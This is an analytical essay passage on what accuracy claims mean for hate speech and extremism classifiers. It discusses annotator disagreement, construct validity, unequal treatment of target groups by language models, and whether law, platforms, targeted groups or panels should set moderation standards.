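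Readers could miss the important choices in a constitution even if it is published, because it is long. Few people are likely to object to a ruling that abuse of a chatbot isn't harassment, but a ruling on genocide denial or deportation decides a political dispute. Both may begin as amendments that an AI agent drafts to stop two models disagreeing, and a reviewer who approves dozens of these may not notice which ones decide political disputes. Berlin and Swanda recognise that boundary rulings are choices about definition, and they leave the final decision on each to a person. But their procedure starts from disagreements between models, so if all the models treat every call for deportation as hateful, for example, no disagreement will alert the reviewer to the choice.

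A platform could reduce these problems by publishing its disputed rulings separately, with its reasons and the main objection to each. It could still withhold the dangerous examples. B would still think the line about expulsion was wrong, but could argue against it instead of quietly clearing comments that the platform wants flagged. How much this achieves depends on whether anyone who can change the line has to consider such arguments.

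## What an accuracy figure means for a contested category

Suppose a company announces that its classifier detects hate speech with 95 per cent accuracy. Annotator A thinks "Send them all back" is hateful, while annotator B thinks it is harsh but legitimate politics. Both will want to know how the company labelled such comments. A sceptic could go further and argue that no such announcement can be true as it stands.

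1. Hate speech and extremism are essentially contested concepts.
2. No standard for applying an essentially contested concept binds everyone who uses it competently.
3. A classifier is simply accurate, with no further qualification, only if its output matches a standard that binds all competent users.
4. So no classifier of hate speech or extremism is simply accurate.

The argument implies that "95 per cent accurate" is incomplete, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way the speaker is facing. It does not imply that all classifiers are equally good or that testing them is pointless.

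### Agreed and disputed posts

The sceptic's argument needs only the premise that competent people now disagree, for good reasons, about some of the posts a classifier has to label. It doesn't depend on the full theory of essential contestedness, so it holds even if, as Evnine would say, a concept without an exemplar is not essentially contested. Even if the dispute ended in 2040, today's accuracy figure would still lack an agreed standard. Mere ambiguity would not support the argument, because the company could then complete its claim by saying which meaning of "hate speech" it had in mind.

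The sceptic overstates how far the disagreement reaches. A and B agree that monkey noises aimed at a Black footballer are hate speech and that a recipe for lentil soup is not. Every serious conception labels such posts the same way, so a classifier that labels them otherwise is wrong. Only posts on which the conceptions differ lack a standard that binds everyone.

An evaluator can give a range for a classifier's accuracy without choosing one conception of hate speech. Suppose every defensible conception gives the same label to 900 of the 1,000 posts in a test set, and the classifier labels 880 of those 900 correctly. On any of these conceptions, its accuracy is then at least 88 per cent, if it is wrong about all 100 disputed posts, and at most 98 per cent, if it is right about all of them. People may dispute which conceptions are defensible, so the range isn't wholly neutral, but it is much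 easier to agree on than a single figure.

### The realist reply

A realist, who thinks one conception of hate speech is the best, can reject the claim that no standard binds A and B, because the best conception would bind them both whether or not they accepted it. "Binds" can mean that everyone accepts a standard or that everyone ought to. A persistent dispute shows only that people don't all accept the same standard, so there could still be one they all ought to accept.

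If realists are right, a classifier could be accurate without qualification even on disputed posts, but the usual test could not establish that it was. An evaluator would need reference labels known to follow the best conception, and A and B can't agree on which labels do.

A company could still argue that A's conception is the best one and score its classifier against it. That would be coherent, but the claim of accuracy would then rest on a moral argument as well as a test, and readers would need to see both. Realism therefore makes little difference to someone reading a company's report. If realism is true, a classifier could be simply accurate on disputed posts, but nobody has shown that the company's classifier is.

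### Accuracy under a named standard

Accuracy can be measured against a stated standard even if that standard isn't universal. A spelling checker that rejects "color" can be accurate for British English, even though other English speakers spell the word that way. Similarly, a company can report how often its classifier's output matches a particular version of its policy, and someone who thinks the policy is wrong can still accept the figure.

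I think this is the right answer to the sceptic, because it gives up only a kind of accuracy that engineers can do without. But the comparison with spelling is limited, because British writers don't usually think Americans have misunderstood how to spell, whereas A and B each think the other has misunderstood what makes speech hateful. When the standard is named, readers know what the classifier has matched, but not whether the standard is a good account of hate speech. Announcements tend to leave the name out. In "detects hate speech with 95 per cent accuracy", the phrase "hate speech" still expresses condemnation, as it ordinarily does, and B will take the sentence as a claim that the flagged comments really are hateful.

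Datasets differ in what they count as hate, so naming one does not fully identify a standard. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tests moderation systems on four English datasets. One defines hate as intentional abuse of vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups. Another, HateCheck, defines it as abuse of a protected group, or of a person for belonging to one, so it might cover "white devil", which the first would not. An average score over all four would mix four standards.

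*Explain the Flag* (2026), which presents a system that identifies and explains hate speech, reports that existing labels could not serve as the reference for the system's definition. A French collection included many texts that were aggressive but not hateful under that definition, and an English one labelled many tweets as harmless that clearly demeaned people for their identity. The paper says these mismatches may be annotation errors or differences of interpretation, and it uses its own annotators instead. If the system had been scored against the old labels, correct applications of its definition would have counted as errors.

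If a platform changes its policy between two reports, a rise in accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent may mean that the classifier improved or that the new policy is easier to apply. "More accurate" has a clear meaning only if the evaluator scores the old and new classifiers against the same standard.

### A worked example

Nikolaev and Mattheis's counts for the Dolma training corpus show how much the choice of definition can matter without affecting accuracy. Of the 200,000 documents, Gemma 4 flagged 195 under the British government's definition of extremism and 205 under Schmid's, with 154 flagged under both.

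If the British flags are the reference labels and the Schmid flags are a classifier's output, the 154 shared documents are true positives. There are 205 − 154 = 51 false positives and 195 − 154 = 41 false negatives. The remaining 199,754 documents are true negatives.

- Accuracy is (154 + 199,754) / 200,000 = 99.95 per cent.
- Precision is 154 / 205 = 75 per cent.
- Recall is 154 / 195 = 79 per cent.

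The table adds Berger's definition and a program that flags nothing. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall for extremist documents and recall for all others.

| Output, scored against the British flags | Mismatches | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmid's definition | 92 | 99.95% | 89.5% | 75% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Berger's definition | 190 | 99.91% | 89.2% | 51% | 78% | 0.62 |
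| Flag nothing | 195 | 99.90% | 50.0% | none | 0% | 0 |

About half of the documents flagged under Berger's definition are errors by the British standard, yet accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The resulting accuracy is barely higher than that of the program that flags nothing.

Accuracy conceals the dispute over definitions because the category is rare, as hate speech was in HarmBench. If one definition flags a share *p* of the documents and another flags a share *q*, they disagree on at most *p* + *q*. The British definition flags 0.0975 per cent and the Schmid definition 0.1025 per cent, so they disagree on at most 0.2 per cent. Even if they flagged no document in common, one measured against the other would be 99.80 per cent accurate.

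Other measures are more informative, but each has limitations. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists balanced accuracy among the measures proposed for categories of unequal size. Here, Schmid's definition and Berger's get nearly the same balanced accuracy, because 97 more false positives among almost 200,000 negatives barely change the score. Kappa distinguishes the two better, although according to the same guide it can be low despite high agreement when a category is rare. Precision and recall need to be reported for the rare category. Anke Stoll's satirical instructions for building a "phony" classifier, in Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues' *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research* (2023), include reporting them for the harmless category, where they are nearly always good. For Schmid's definition, for example, precision for the non-extremist category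 is 99.98 per cent.

We cannot tell from any of these measures which definition is at fault. If we make Schmid's flags the reference and the British ones the output, accuracy stays the same and precision and recall swap. If we instead keep Schmid's flags as the output but use Berger's as the reference, recall drops from 79 to 51 per cent.

Some of the mismatches are noise, because Gemma applied each definition slightly inconsistently. If we count only the documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, Schmid's definition has a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent against the British one. The difference between the definitions is then smaller, but accuracy would still have hidden it.

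### Half the posts in HateXplain

A single accuracy figure can also hide disagreement among annotators. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts.

They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned only the majority label for each post. The second learned each label's share of the votes, so a post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive counted as two-thirds hate speech. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately, and the researchers averaged those predictions. The table gives the percentage of test posts on which each version matched the majority label.

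| Test posts | Majority labels | Proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Annotators agreed | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Annotators split | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Split only between hate speech and offensive | 59.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |

The overall figure of 69 per cent is therefore an average of about 80 per cent on agreed posts and 58 per cent or less on disputed ones. On posts that had split the annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", the version trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong, compared with 0.50 for the version trained on each annotator's labels separately. A platform could use the lower confidence to send such posts to a person.

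Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods recovers accuracy on disputed posts, but there may not have been much to recover. Suppose that 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40 per cent would not. A panel of three splits two to one in favour of "hateful" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and two to one against with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. When the panel splits, the majority label is therefore "hateful" 0.432 / 0.720 = 60 per cent of the time. A classifier that always gave the more popular answer would score 60 per cent on those posts, and it could do better only by predicting who was on the panel. HateXplain has three labels and its posts vary, so the calculation does not transfer exactly, but a score of 58 per cent on split posts is not clearly bad.

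Some of the errors are clearer than others. On split posts, the version trained on majority labels matched the majority 57.9 per cent of the time and the dissenter 29.1 per cent. In the remaining 13 per cent it chose a label that none of the three annotators had chosen. About half of the test posts were split, so its errors in every 100 test posts were roughly these:

- 10 posts where it contradicted a unanimous panel
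- 6 posts where the panel split and it chose a label nobody had chosen
- 14 posts where it sided with the dissenter.

Nearly half of its recorded errors were therefore answers that one annotator in three had given. This assumes that both percentages refer to all the split posts. The paper also reports that roughly 70 per cent of predictions on these posts matched the majority, which does not fit its accuracy figures.

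### Same words, different labels

HateXplain provides some evidence on whether annotators who disagreed were just careless, because annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that had divided the panel between hate speech and offensive. They measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number at least one had marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2 per cent had an overlap of at least one half, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for these pairs and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

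When annotators highlight overlapping text but choose different labels, they are less likely to have read different things into the post, but they may still have been careless. If a short post contains one slur, even a tired annotator will probably highlight it and may then click on the wrong label. The overlap also fits two kinds of considered disagreement. The annotators may agree about what makes a post hateful but draw the line in different places, which is how Muhumuza and colleagues interpret it, or they may disagree about what makes it hateful. A ruling would settle only the first kind. Asking the annotators for reasons, as Schouten and colleagues did, would help to tell the two apart.

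In the HateXplain test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6 per cent) divided annotators only between hate speech and offensive language. At least one annotator thought the post was normal in the other 57 per cent. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the 42.6 per cent as a share of all disagreement in HateXplain. The significance test quoted beside that figure is for a different finding, that the likelihood of disagreement varies with a post's majority label. Annotators split on 67.9 per cent of offensive posts, 50.5 per cent of hateful ones and 35.5 per cent of normal ones.

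How much the boundary matters also depends on what the classifier is for. A platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts could merge the two labels, and all 405 disputes would no longer affect its accuracy figure. *To Jev or Not?* instead merges offensive with normal in its two-way test, so the disputes still affect the result.

Muhumuza and colleagues concede several limits. With three annotators per post, they cannot tell whether a disagreement reflects a real difference in threshold or one person's misreading. HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether disagreements are related to background. They tested only one dataset and one family of models. They also accept that averaging the predictions for separate annotators may have removed the minority views those predictions had captured.

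### A ceiling on agreement

The share of split posts limits how well any classifier can agree with individual annotators. Suppose a classifier matches every majority label in HateXplain, so that its reported accuracy is 100 per cent. On the 51.3 per cent of training posts where the annotators agreed, it matches all three of them. On a post that split two to one, it matches two of the three. Its agreement with individual labels is therefore

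0.513 × 1 + 0.487 × 2/3 ≈ 0.84

A classifier that gives one label per post can agree with at most about 84 per cent of the annotators' judgements, because the majority label already matches as many of them as possible. The maximum is lower if some posts split annotators three ways. Even a classifier with a perfect score against the reference labels therefore disagrees with at least about 16 per cent of the judgements that produced them.

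The ceiling does not show that 16 per cent of the labels express reasonable dissent, because some are slips, which a classifier should not try to match. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier method that tried to remove the slips first. It estimated how consistently annotators gave the same answer and used this to separate their stable opinions from noise. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI calls these opinions "primary labels" in its account of the work. The method then compares each prediction with individual annotators' primary labels instead of with one aggregated label.

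Suppose three of ten annotators would always flag "Send them all back" and seven would always clear it. A classifier that clears the comment is completely right by majority vote, but under this method it agrees with 70 per cent of the annotators. In toxic comment detection, this correction to the reference lowered the same classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73 on the ranking measure that Girón and colleagues used.

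The lower figure, 0.73, measures how often someone with a settled opinion will agree with the classifier. That doesn't make it the true performance or 0.95 an illusion. A platform with a stipulated definition needs to know how well the classifier applies it, and an annotator who consistently ignores that definition is wrong for this purpose. The method also depends on estimates of annotators' consistency, and researchers seldom ask annotators to label the same post twice. Still, Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 that a task could look nearly solved because the evaluation had left out the people who disagreed, and the HateXplain results are a recent example of the same effect.

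### Construct validity

Even if a platform's annotators agree almost perfectly and its classifier matches their labels, those labels may not capture hate speech. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science to the evaluation of AI systems. The framework starts from a background concept, which is everything people understand by a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build instruments such as guidelines and classifiers, and use them to produce measurements. Debates about validity can be conceptual or operational. When A and B argue about whether the definition should cover demands for expulsion, their debate is conceptual. It would be operational if they were arguing about whether the classifier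 finds the demands that the definition covers.

Wallach and colleagues divide content validity, one of several kinds of evidence about a measurement, into three parts:

- contestedness, which concerns whether people dispute the concept or how to measure it
- substantive validity, which concerns whether the definition includes everything it should and nothing else
- structural validity, which concerns whether the parts of the definition combine in the right way.

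Evaluators should investigate and report contestedness alongside accuracy. In one example involving text that demeans social groups, people affected by such text might object to the linguistic patterns chosen to identify it, or point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". An accuracy score could not reveal that omission, because the reference labels would leave out the same pattern.

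Some researchers describe checking a classifier against labelled data as a very narrow approach to validity, and abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels. Other tests of validity can expose problems that labels miss. For example, a classifier's hate speech scores should not simply track how much profanity a post contains. Evaluators should also consider consequences, such as the removal of posts in which members of a group describe abuse they have suffered.

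These tests don't decide between A and B, because two classifiers, one built on each annotator's conception, could both avoid confusing hatred with profanity. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. The framework is still useful because it makes B's objection to the platform's definition part of the evaluation.

Explicit definitions are so hard to write that separate attempts produce different measures. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three structured specifications of "hate-based rhetoric". A language model wrote one from a single prompt, a group of AI agents wrote another after reviewing the literature, and the researchers derived the third from an existing coding manual. An expert rated each one 1 out of 5 for clarity.

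The team then labelled the same texts under each specification and tested how well the labels from one predicted the labels from another. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), the six scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Part of the shortfall from 1 may come from noisy labels or from one specification making finer distinctions than another, and the only expert was a co-author. But readers clearly need to know more than that an evaluator wrote down a definition to understand what the classifier measures.

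### Does the classifier use one standard for every group?

A classifier can match its reference labels well and still apply different standards to different groups. Researchers who design tests of ability or attitude require measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way for every group. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models for measurement invariance in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*.

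One study used 421 sentence templates from the HateCheck benchmark, 325 of which were labelled hateful in the benchmark. Each template was filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, changing only the name of the group. For each template, the study compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent on HateCheck as a whole. But Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two statements about women. Hy4 Preview missed roughly one in ten hateful statements about women, but these misses hardly affect a score averaged over seven groups.

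The models also gave reasons for their labels. Hy4 cleared "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hostility towards a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 had missed the version about women, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. They acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a moderator who relied on them would be applying different criteria to the same sentence depending on the group it mentioned.

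The different labels might be right, since the same wording can mean different things when applied to different groups. People often say "women like you" in a quarrel with one woman, whereas "trans people like you" seems to draw attention to the group more deliberately. This defence is weak for "I have so much disdain for these women", which Hy4 and DeepSeek cleared although they flagged the version about trans people. It is weaker still for a threat to murder "that woman", which DeepSeek cleared when given HateCheck's definition, although it flagged the same threat for all six other groups.

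Whether labels should stay the same when one target group is swapped for another depends partly on the definition of hate speech. Someone who follows Waldron in tying hate speech to the standing of non-dominant groups would expect some labels to change when "Black" is replaced with "white". HateCheck's seven groups mostly avoid this problem, but an evaluator who adds others must first decide which groups the standard should treat alike.

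Adding HateCheck's own definition to the prompt did not reliably close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and both changes could be due to chance. For immigrants, the definition made Hy4's score worse, raising the excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's explanations cited the absence of immigrants from the list. But HateCheck labels attacks on immigrants as hateful. Hy4's changed answers were therefore errors according to the benchmark's labels but arguably corrections according to its definition, so even "accurate under HateCheck's standard" is ambiguous in these cases.

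Errors shared by all the models can indicate that their concept of hate speech differs from the benchmark's. All four models labelled the same 26 texts differently from HateCheck, whereas about three such texts would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26, 24 targeted an individual or a group not protected under HateCheck's definition, as in "You are human garbage". The models seem to apply a broader concept of hate speech than the benchmark does. An evaluator could retrain the models, change the benchmark or report the difference, but more careful labelling under the same definition would not remove it.

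Wang and Song tested four models by Chinese developers on artificial English sentences, so the size of the gap may differ for other models and for real posts. Their results still show that a model can score high on a respected benchmark while applying unequal standards.

### What an accuracy claim should state

Anyone who reports a classifier's accuracy on a contested category should first identify the standard it was measured against, including the version of the policy and any rulings on disputed cases. Wallach and colleagues recommend that every measurement come with a clear description of the definition, the instruments and the checks on validity.

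Readers also need to know who the annotators were, how many labelled each post, how the company combined their labels, and whether it asked for their own views or told them to apply its policy. Without these details, readers can't tell what disagreement among the annotators means, as is the case with HateXplain.

An accuracy claim should state how common the category was in the test data, because precision depends on it. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Its precision is about 99 per cent on a test set in which half the posts are hateful. Its precision would be about 19 per cent if only 0.29 per cent of posts were hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter.

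Finally, the company should report results on disputed cases separately. Disagreement among annotators identifies only some of these cases, because trained reviewers who apply the same policy will give the same labels even if they think the policy is mistaken. To find the rest, an evaluator has to score the same output under a rival definition, as in the Dolma example.

An invented report might read:

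"Three trained reviewers applied version 4 of our policy to a random sample of 100,000 posts and found 300 hateful. The classifier flagged 400 posts, including 240 of those 300. The reviewers split on 500 posts, and the classifier matched their majority on 310 of these. Our policy does not count a demand to expel a national group as hateful in itself. If it did, 400 posts would have been hateful, and the classifier would have flagged 260 of them."

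Under the company's policy, the classifier has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. Under A's conception, both are 65 per cent. The company could also use the same results to announce that the classifier is 99.8 per cent accurate. Labelling under two definitions costs more, and the company could choose a second definition that makes its classifier look good, so critics should be able to propose others.

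## Who should set the standard a classifier applies

A and B could check every figure in a company's accuracy report and still disagree about whether a demand to expel a national group is hateful. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, borrows a distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. People face uncertainty when they lack information, and equivocality when they interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but only argument and negotiation can reduce equivocality. Li concludes that people must lead tasks that involve equivocality, with AI in support. Li is right about choosing a moderation rule, but a classifier may still be able to apply the rule once someone has chosen it and taken responsibility for it.

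That someone could be a legislature, the platform, the groups that posts attack, a panel of ordinary people, or each individual reader.

### The law of the place

Legislators answer to voters, so anyone who dislikes a hate speech law can campaign to change it. Courts give public reasons and hear appeals. Few platforms give their users as much control. A platform that applies a country's hate speech law also holds its users there to the same standard as everyone else in that country.

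Russia is a hard case for the view that national law should set the standard. In November 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation of that name existed, and courts have since punished people for displaying rainbow symbols. A classifier that flagged rainbow flags as extremist could be highly accurate by the standard of Russian law.

Defenders of this answer can say they mean democratic law that respects human rights. That excludes the Russian ruling, but only by appealing to a standard other than local law, and democracies can fail that standard too. According to UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the UN Human Rights Committee criticised vaguely worded laws against "extremism" in November 2026. Its vice-chair named Britain, along with Russia, China, North Korea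 and Israel, among the countries whose conduct had prompted the committee to act.

Legislators also face a narrower question than platforms do. They decide what to punish, and many people who find "Arabs out of France" hateful would not prosecute its author. A site that removed only illegal posts would keep a lot of abuse that its users reasonably want gone. A statute may not even settle which posts are illegal, since the legally trained annotators in Korre's study often disagreed about what a statute covered.

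Posts also cross borders. If a platform removes a post worldwide whenever any country prohibits it, the strictest country sets the rule for everyone. If the platform blocks the post only where it is illegal, each country's law sets the minimum that must be blocked there, and the platform still needs a standard for posts that are legal.

### Lists of banned organisations

Governments can spare moderators some judgements about extremism by publishing lists of banned organisations. A moderator applying the British definition of extremism has to decide whether a group's ideology is based on hatred or intolerance. With a list, she only has to check whether the group is on it and whether the post supports the group. An official is responsible for each listing, and a court can review it. But lists don't help with people who belong to no organisation, and people who disagree about who is an extremist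 will also disagree about who should be listed.

That argument has reached Britain's highest court in the case of Palestine Action, a group that damages the property of arms companies and their business partners. On 20 June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military planes. The Home Secretary confirmed the same day that she would ban the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries a sentence of up to 14 years. Posting "I support Palestine Action" could therefore be a crime from 5 July, though it was lawful the day before.

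A ban has two main legal requirements: the Home Secretary must believe that the organisation is concerned in terrorism, and the ban must be proportionate. The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism to include serious damage to property if the aim is to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, did not dispute that some of the group's actions met this definition, but she argued that the ban was unlawful. Her lawyer counted three such actions out of 385, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026).

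In February 2026, three Divisional Court judges agreed with her in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. They thought the group's terrorist acts had not yet reached a scale that justified restricting its peaceful supporters, and that the ordinary criminal law could deal with its crimes. They also ruled that the Home Secretary had broken her own policy by counting the extra powers that come with a ban as a reason for imposing it.

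In June five Court of Appeal judges reversed both findings (*Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on lawful speech, but gave more weight to the group's escalating activities and to the Home Secretary's assessment of future risk. The two courts applied the same definition of terrorism to largely the same facts. They differed mainly on how much harm justifies restricting speech and how far judges should defer to a minister on that question.

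According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026), the chief justice, Sue Carr, said that Palestine Action was not a civil disobedience group "like the suffragettes, operating transparently in the open". But the suffragettes who set fire to buildings would probably also have met the Act's definition of terrorism. Anyone who thinks it would have been wrong to ban them needs a reason other than the definition, such as their openness, the lack of alternatives or the justice of their cause. Cassam and his critics disagree about these same judgements.

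The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026) concerns only whether the ban is compatible with freedom of expression and assembly, because the justices refused permission to appeal on the Home Secretary's policy. They heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and had not ruled by 3 December. The ban remained in force throughout the litigation, and campaigners count about 4,200 arrests by early November.

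Even when the list is undisputed, moderators still have to judge content. Of the statements "I support Palestine Action", "The ban on Palestine Action is a mistake" and "Stop arming Israel", only the first clearly expresses support for the group, and the Court of Appeal stressed that people could still support the Palestinian cause and protest against the arms company Elbit. A platform that fears penalties for leaving up illegal posts may remove all three. Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, warned the regulator Ofcom about these confusions. Its *Letter to Ofcom following unlawful ban ruling* (2026) alleged that removals had since escalated on Instagram, TikTok and X. The organisation campaigns on this issue, and without the platforms' records nobody can tell how many of the removed posts were lawful.

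One government's list can also influence another's. In August 2026 the US sanctioned Palestine Action, and the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* introduced the group as banned in Britain. If the UK Supreme Court quashes the British ban, the American listing will not automatically end. The US also has more than one list. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) explains that these sanctions are legally distinct from designation as a foreign terrorist organisation, although The Times of Israel reported that the group had been designated as one.

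Governments also take groups off their terrorist lists. On 24 August 2026, the United States revoked its designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A classifier trained on the earlier list may still flag praise for the group. Anyone who reports accuracy against a list therefore needs to name the list and its date.

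### The platform's own rule

A platform can write one rule for every country, publish it, and change it quickly if it works badly. Platforms can also set different rules to suit their purposes. A support forum for refugees might ban calls for deportation that a political debate site allows, and people can choose which to join. A published rule gives evaluators a definite standard to measure a classifier against.

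The difficulty is that the company can change the rule by itself. On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and relaxed it. The new version allowed users, among other things, to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation.

Suppose that on 6 January a classifier flagged 400 posts, and 300 of them broke the policy, including 60 that broke it only by calling gay people mentally ill. The classifier's precision was 300 / 400 = 75 per cent. If evaluators scored the same flags two days later, when the policy no longer banned that claim, its precision would be 240 / 400 = 60 per cent, although neither the posts nor the classifier had changed.

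Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave two main reasons for the changes. The company thought one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. He also thought the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender were too restrictive, since people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

These reasons call for different remedies. If a company removes posts that its policy allows, it should enforce the policy better, and Meta said that its systems would need more confidence before removing a post. Rewriting the policy addresses only the second reason, a view about what people should be free to say. An error rate can't show that this view is right, because it counts errors against whatever policy is in force.

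GLAAD, an American LGBT advocacy organisation, said the new rules gave people permission to attack LGBT people, women and immigrants. The exception that lets users call gay people mentally ill is also selective, because Meta continued to prohibit the same insult when based on race or religion. Meta justified the exception by citing political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people. But people argue about Islam in politics too, so debate alone does not explain why the exception covers insults against gay people but not Muslims.

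The Oversight Board responded in April 2025. It said Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly what assessment, if any, it had made of their effects on human rights. The Board told Meta to examine how the changes might harm LGBT people, among others, and to report on its progress every six months. It also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy. But it didn't reject the new approach altogether. On the same day, it upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos, one objecting to a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and the other to a transgender athlete in a girls' race.

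The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its proposals for changing policy are only recommendations. Independent review is therefore a better answer to complaints about how the standard is applied than to complaints about the standard itself. Defenders of platform rules can add that unhappy users are free to leave. This helps people who want a different forum, but if a woman leaves Facebook because people there are attacking her, they can keep attacking her after she has gone.

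### The people a post attacks

People who are often attacked tend to recognise coded language that others miss, and they know how the attacks affect them. If Waldron is right that hate speech undermines people's assurance of equal standing, members of the targeted group are well placed to say whether they still have that assurance. They also suffer most of the harm when a moderator wrongly clears a post.

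But members of the same group disagree about what counts as an attack on them. Many Jewish organisations support the definition of antisemitism adopted in 2016 by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. One of its examples of possible antisemitism, depending on context, is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. In 2021 a group of scholars, many of them Jewish, published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism as an alternative. It says that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not in itself antisemitic. A platform that wanted to follow Jewish opinion about posts on Israel would have to choose between conflicting Jewish views.

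Asking established organisations to speak for a targeted group would favour members with the time and money to run them. A random sample of members would avoid this, but the majority could then overrule a minority within the group, such as gay Muslims or Black women. It may also be unclear which group is the target. If a preacher condemns gay people and a critic calls his church hateful, each side may claim to be under attack.

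It is better to give targeted people's judgement weight without making it final. A platform could have several members of the targeted group label a sample of posts, and send a type of post for closer review whenever many of them see an attack that other annotators miss. This uses their knowledge without assuming they all agree. The platform would still have to decide how many objections are enough and what to do when they are evenly split.

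### Panels

A panel lets people with different views vote on a post. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed a version called jury learning, which trains a model to predict how each annotator in a large dataset would label a new post. The person running the system then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, at least four of them Black. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their votes and reports the typical verdict. When the researchers asked moderators to choose juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

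The best argument for jury learning is that every reference label already comes from some panel, usually whoever signed up for the work. Jury learning makes the panel's composition a deliberate choice that others can see and criticise.

An ordinary random panel can fail a small minority badly. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, and all its members find a phrase hateful, but only 20 per cent of everyone else does. The probability that a randomly chosen person finds it hateful is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. A majority of a random panel of twelve would call the phrase hateful only about 1 per cent of the time, and more than half of such panels would contain no member of the group.

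If the platform reserves six of the twelve seats for the group, those six all vote "hateful" and the panel needs only one more vote. The chance that at least one of the other six agrees is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. The phrase and everyone's opinion of it are the same, so the result depends on how the platform allocates the seats. Publishing the allocation with its reasons would be fairer than leaving it to chance, but A and B might disagree about that as well.

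A platform also has to decide which country to draw its panel from. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 posts after reading the same definition, and a majority vote decided each country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain.

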